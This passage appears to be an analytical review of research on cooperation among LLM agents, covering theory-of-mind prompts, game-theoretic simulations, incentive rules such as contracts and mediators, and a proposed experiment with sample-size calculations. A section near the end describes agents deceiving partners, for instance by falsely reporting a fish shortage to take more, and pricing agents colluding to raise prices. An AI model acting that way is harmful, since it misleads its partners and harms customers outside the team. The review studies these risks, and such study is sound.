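Only 39 of the 242 records they coded (16%) met this standard, and another 21 were ambiguous. They had already excluded 258 records of mathematics tasks in which an agent worked with a program that only ran code, so the agent had no partner whose beliefs it could misread. Including those records lowers the share to 8%.

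Multiplying these shares by 37% gives a rough estimate that 3% to 6% of all failures come from clearly misreading another agent. Including the ambiguous cases and excluding the mathematics tasks raises the estimate to about 9%. The true figure could be higher, because the standard excludes cases where the record is unclear. The share also varied greatly between systems. Among 53 records of GPT-4o agents writing software, 28 met the standard, which would put the share of all failures at about 20%. None of the 86 records from CodeLlama, a weaker model, met it, often because its agents repeated their prompts or got stuck in loops.

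In the four-team example, 59% of reports fail. If 6% of those failures came from misreading other agents, a prompt that prevented all of them would raise the success rate from 41% to about 44.5%. A prompt that prevented a fifth of them would add only 0.7 points. These figures are optimistic, because a failed run often contains several errors, and fixing one may not be enough to make it succeed.

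## Prompting as a way to shape how agents behave

A theory-of-mind prompt takes almost no effort to add, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile. Riedl makes the bigger claim that designers can use prompts to turn groups of agents "from mere aggregates to higher-order collectives". If so, a designer might get agents to cooperate just by telling them to think about one another.

### Three versions of the claim

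The claim that prompting shapes how agents behave could mean that the prompt changes behaviour, that it changes behaviour in the direction the designer wants, or that it keeps doing so in new tasks.

Researchers can test whether a prompt changes behaviour by adding it to randomly chosen runs and looking for any reliable difference from the others. Riedl did this and found that the agents' guesses fitted together differently in runs with the prompt.

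To show that the change is in the intended direction, researchers also have to decide beforehand what they want and measure it. Riedl's groups became more predictable but not significantly more successful, which is the intended change only if the designer wanted predictable groups rather than more solved games. The small shift towards the group's best outcome in Kumar and colleagues' games is better evidence of a change in the intended direction.

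The claim about new tasks needs the most evidence. Researchers have to keep the prompt's wording unchanged while trying it on tasks, models and partners they didn't use to develop it. Riedl tried other models but only one game, while Kumar and colleagues also tried a long task, where accuracy and quality didn't improve.

Designers have other ways to influence agents, and some have much larger effects.

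### Telling agents to be cooperative or aggressive

A designer can ask directly for the behaviour they want. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program. The payoffs were the same as in Jung's experiments, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.

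GPT-4o's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another, and its neutral ones did so 99% of the time, so asking for cooperation made almost no difference. Asking for aggression reduced cooperation sharply, to only 26% to 30% of rounds.

Aggression can also sustain itself. When two of GPT-4o's aggressive strategies played each other, each earned 1.81 points per round, while a cooperative strategy earned 1.55 against an aggressive one. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players in which copies of successful players replaced others until only one attitude remained. With eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, an aggressive and a cooperative player would each average about 1.94 points per round by the published payoffs. This equal payoff fits the result that aggression took over in 66% of these populations, about the same as its initial share. When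 the three attitudes started with equal numbers, aggression took over in only 14%.

In another version, the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it. Aggressive strategies then earned 2.57 points against cooperative ones, up from 2.09, and Willis and colleagues warn that this makes aggression more attractive. But the cooperative strategies gained even more, from 1.55 to 2.53, because the rewritten aggressive strategies cooperated more often. That added cooperation also explains part of the aggressive strategies' own gain.

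*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, compared prompts that asked for a collective attitude with prompts that asked for a selfish one. The table shows how often the resulting strategies cooperated in four-player games.

| Model | Public goods, collective | Public goods, selfish | Collective risk, collective | Collective risk, selfish |
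|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 79% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 70% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 91% | 24% |

These effects are large and in the intended direction, but more cooperation wasn't always better. In this collective-risk game, a group avoids disaster if half its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. Groups with only collective strategies therefore did worse than groups in which about half the strategies were collective. A theory-of-mind prompt might help, because an agent must predict how many others will contribute to tell whether its own contribution is needed.

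A bigger problem is that users can choose a different prompt. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. Welfare in the table ranges from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
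| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because it changes how much a contributor gets back. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and the whole group shares it equally, so a contributor in a group of *n* gets back 2/*n* of what it gave. That is half in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, who then do very well, so other agents imitate them.

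A theory-of-mind prompt that made agents more generous would have the same weakness. Even if it worked as intended, users whose agents kept losing money to others would remove it.

### Asking "What if everybody does that?"

Another kind of prompt has agents imagine everyone acting as they do. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested one in simulations where five agents shared a resource. In the best-known version, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, fishing ends for good. When the lake is full, the agents can catch 50 tons a month in total, or ten each, without reducing the stock.

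Most models emptied the lake almost immediately. Piatti and colleagues then warned each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Across the three resources they tested, the stock lasted an average of four months longer, out of a possible 12.

But the amount in that sentence was the sustainable limit, so the prompt also gave the agents the answer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test, with three runs per setup for most models. Its results suggest that much of the prompt's effect came from stating the limit.

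| Model | Months survived, standard | Months survived, with the sentence | Tons per agent, standard | Tons per agent, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 32.7 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71.3 | 115.9 |

GPT-4o's agents already kept the lake's fish from running out without the added sentence, but they fished too cautiously. With it, they caught far more, almost the sustainable maximum of 120 tons each. If the sentence had worked by making them more considerate, they should have caught the same amount or less. GPT-4o mini's agents caught exactly 120 tons each, or ten tons a month. To separate the effect of asking "What if everybody does that?" from the effect of stating the limit, researchers could give some agents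 only the question and others only the limit.

Curvo and colleagues also changed the story but kept the mathematics the same, so that agents had to clear rubbish from a shared house. Llama 2 13B and GPT-4o mini both lasted 12 months in this version, although the added sentence hadn't helped Llama 2 13B at all. Changing the story can therefore affect behaviour at least as much as telling agents how to reason, which is a reason to test any prompt in several settings.

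Piatti and colleagues tested whether models could work out the sustainable limit by forming beliefs about the other agents. Models that did better on this test also did better in the simulation, with accuracy explaining 82% of the variation in survival. But accuracy on a test in which models chose a sustainable catch on their own explained 92%, so the link may reflect general competence more than theory of mind.

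Cooperation also suffered when an agent with different goals joined the group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a routine before the newcomer arrived, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

### Changing the incentives

Designers can also change the rules so that even selfish agents gain by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas. It instructed every agent to maximise its own points and paired six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in every combination.

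In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Here is how three of the rules can change the best choice:

- **Contract:** A lone defector must pay its partner *t* points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − *t* instead of 2 for cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns *t* instead of 1 for defecting. If *t* is more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the partner does.
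- **Mediator:** Players may let a third party choose for them. It cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. A player whose partner uses the mediator earns 2 by joining and at most 1 by staying out.
- **Repetition:** After each round, there is an 80% chance of another. If both players cooperate until someone defects and then always defect, steady cooperation earns an average of 2/0.2 = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 and then an average of 4 more.

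Tewolde and colleagues also tested a reputation setting, in which partners change every round but can see each other's past choices. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Rule | Mixed population | After selection |
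|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with only the partner's record shown | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Under these rules, agents that cooperate at the right times earn more, so users who care only about their own results have a reason to keep them. In Willis's 2026 simulations, selection had the opposite effect and mostly drove out cooperative prompts in large groups. Tewolde and colleagues argue that prompts for good behaviour, unlike the rules, depend on well-meaning users and developers and may not hold up against real incentives.

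These rules need to be enforced, which is easy in a game where a program records every move. In a scientific workflow, a contract that penalised careless work would need a reliable way to detect it. The details of a rule also affect whether it helps. In Kumar and colleagues' common-pool game, play was 0.048 farther from the group's best outcome when agents could fine group members than when they couldn't, a difference slightly larger than the theory-of-mind prompt's benefit. One possible reason is that punishing someone costs the punisher a token while everyone shares the benefit, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others.

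Theory of mind still matters in a repeated game, because constant defection remains a Nash equilibrium and a player has to judge whether its partner will reward cooperation. So a theory-of-mind prompt may be more useful alongside rules such as repetition than in place of them.

### Training an agent to represent its partner

Theory of mind can also come from training. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to anticipate its partner's reasoning without putting it into words.

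During training, the partner is a copy of the same model and writes out its reasoning. A program takes ten vectors (lists of numbers) from the partner's internal activity at different points in that text. The agent being trained sees only its own side of the game and has to generate ten matching vectors. Its training loss is

L = 1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where zₖ is one of the partner's vectors and ẑₖ is the agent's prediction of it. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a perfect match gives a loss of zero. Training doesn't reward the agent for winning. In a real game, the agent generates its ten vectors first, then reasons in words and acts.

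Sivakumaran and colleagues compared this method with instructing the agent, in a text prompt, to consider its partner's observations, goals and likely next actions. They also asked agents multiple-choice questions about their partners in the cooking game Overcooked.

| Agent | Overcooked score | Hanabi score | Questions about partner's beliefs | Questions about partner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
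| Untrained | 94.7 | 8.9 | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | 96.4 | 9.6 | 40.0% | 56.3% |
| Trained | 106.7 | 11.3 | 52.3% | 64.0% |

An agent that could see its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7 in Overcooked, 23 points more than the untrained agent. The prompt raised the untrained agent's score by only 1.7 points, while training raised it by 12. The prompt also barely changed the agent's answers about its partner, so it seems to have encouraged the model to think about its partner without making it better at doing so. The untrained model scored higher than it did with the prompt, reaching 98.7, when it reasoned three times and took the majority choice, with no added instruction about the partner.

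The evidence is weaker for a negotiation game, where 71% of the trained agent's games ended in a deal, compared with 68% for the prompted agent and 62% for the untrained agent. The main text describes the improvement over every alternative as significant, but the appendix reports p-values of 0.607 against the prompted agent and 0.078 against the untrained agent, so the difference from the prompted agent could easily be due to chance.

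The training carried over to new partners. In Overcooked, teams that paired GPT-5.4 with the trained agent scored an average of 17.3 points more than teams that paired it with the untrained agent. But the researchers trained on examples from each game, so these results don't show that the skill transfers to a new task. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

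### Better predictions can serve any goal

The same training also helped agents work against others. In Decrypto, a word game, one player gives clues to a secret code, a teammate tries to decode them, and an opponent tries to intercept the code. Training raised the teammate's win rate from 10.4% to 14.8% and the interceptor's from 87.4% to 93.5%. Willis and colleagues use the term "differential capabilities" for social skills that can be used to help or harm.

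In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, predicting the partner's move more accurately doesn't change a selfish agent's best choice, and the same can be true of an agent that cares about its partner. Suppose the agent values each of its partner's points *w* times as much as one of its own. In the version from *CoopEval*, cooperating instead of defecting always lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, so the agent should cooperate if *w* is more than one half, whatever it expects its partner to do.

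Prediction is also useful for deception. To mislead a partner, an agent has to predict what the partner will believe after a false message and how the partner will then act. In the shared lake, for example, an agent could know that the others would fish less if they thought stocks were low, so it could falsely report a shortage and take more for itself.

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set prices. Each shop gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they both keep prices high, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents learn to cooperate, customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods for sustaining cooperation could support this kind of collusion.

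One reply, supported by good evidence, is that shared goals and incentives decide how agents use their understanding of one another. In *CoopEval*, the same models with the same selfish goal almost always defected under one set of rules and mostly cooperated under others. Agents that share a single score, as in Riedl's game, gain nothing by deceiving a teammate.

The reply works for a team whose goals one designer controls. For such a team, the main question about a theory-of-mind prompt is whether it helps. The reply is less reassuring when agents belong to different people, because no single designer sets all the goals. Shared goals also don't protect people outside the team. The two pricing agents, for example, collude because they share the goal of high prices.

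### A fair test

None of the experiments with theory-of-mind prompts fully separates the effect of thinking about others from the effects of whatever else the prompt adds. A better test could use Kumar's workflow and give every agent two extra passages, each the same length in all conditions.

| Condition | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral background text | Think carefully about the data and methods. |
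| Persona only | An invented identity | Think carefully about the data and methods. |
| Prompt only | Neutral background text | Think about what your teammates and the next team know, need and will do. |
| Both | An invented identity | Think about what your teammates and the next team know, need and will do. |
| Direct hint | Neutral background text | List missing values, odd column names and failed checks for the next team. |

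Comparing the theory-of-mind prompt with the control tests whether thinking about other agents helps more than extra thinking alone. The prompt-only condition, which Riedl's design lacks, tests whether the instructions work without personas. The direct hint tests whether better handovers can improve the reports at all. If the hint helps but the prompt doesn't, the agents probably either aren't working out what their colleagues need or aren't acting on it. If neither helps, poor handovers probably aren't what limits the reports.

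Graders should score the finished reports without knowing which prompt the agents had. The researchers should choose one main score in advance and record coordination and generosity separately, so that a change in either isn't mistaken for better work.

The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²

where *d* is the smallest gain worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of 0.023, the size of the completeness effect in Kumar's workflow, and a standard deviation of 0.20, this gives

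n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.04/0.000529 ≈ 1,190

Each condition needs about 1,200 runs, for a total of about 6,000 across all five. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 9 cents per run in the workflow, so the whole experiment would cost about $540 plus grading. Other aims or assumptions would change these estimates considerably.

| Aim or assumption | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.023, standard deviation of 0.20 | 1,190 |
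| Standard deviation of 0.24 instead | 1,710 |
| Gain half as large | 4,740 |
| Gain of 0.05 | 250 |
| Stricter threshold for comparing four conditions with the control | 1,690 |
| Detecting whether personas change the prompt's effect by 0.023 | 2,370 |

These figures apply to a single model. A claim about models in general also requires testing enough models, because the prompt may help some and hurt others. Suppose the standard deviation of its true effect across models is 0.05. Even with unlimited runs of each model, the average over *M* models would have a standard error of 0.05/√*M*. Detecting a gain of 0.023 requires a standard error of about 0.0082, which takes 37 models. The same reasoning applies to tasks, so a workflow with only four datasets can't establish that a prompt will work on a fifth.
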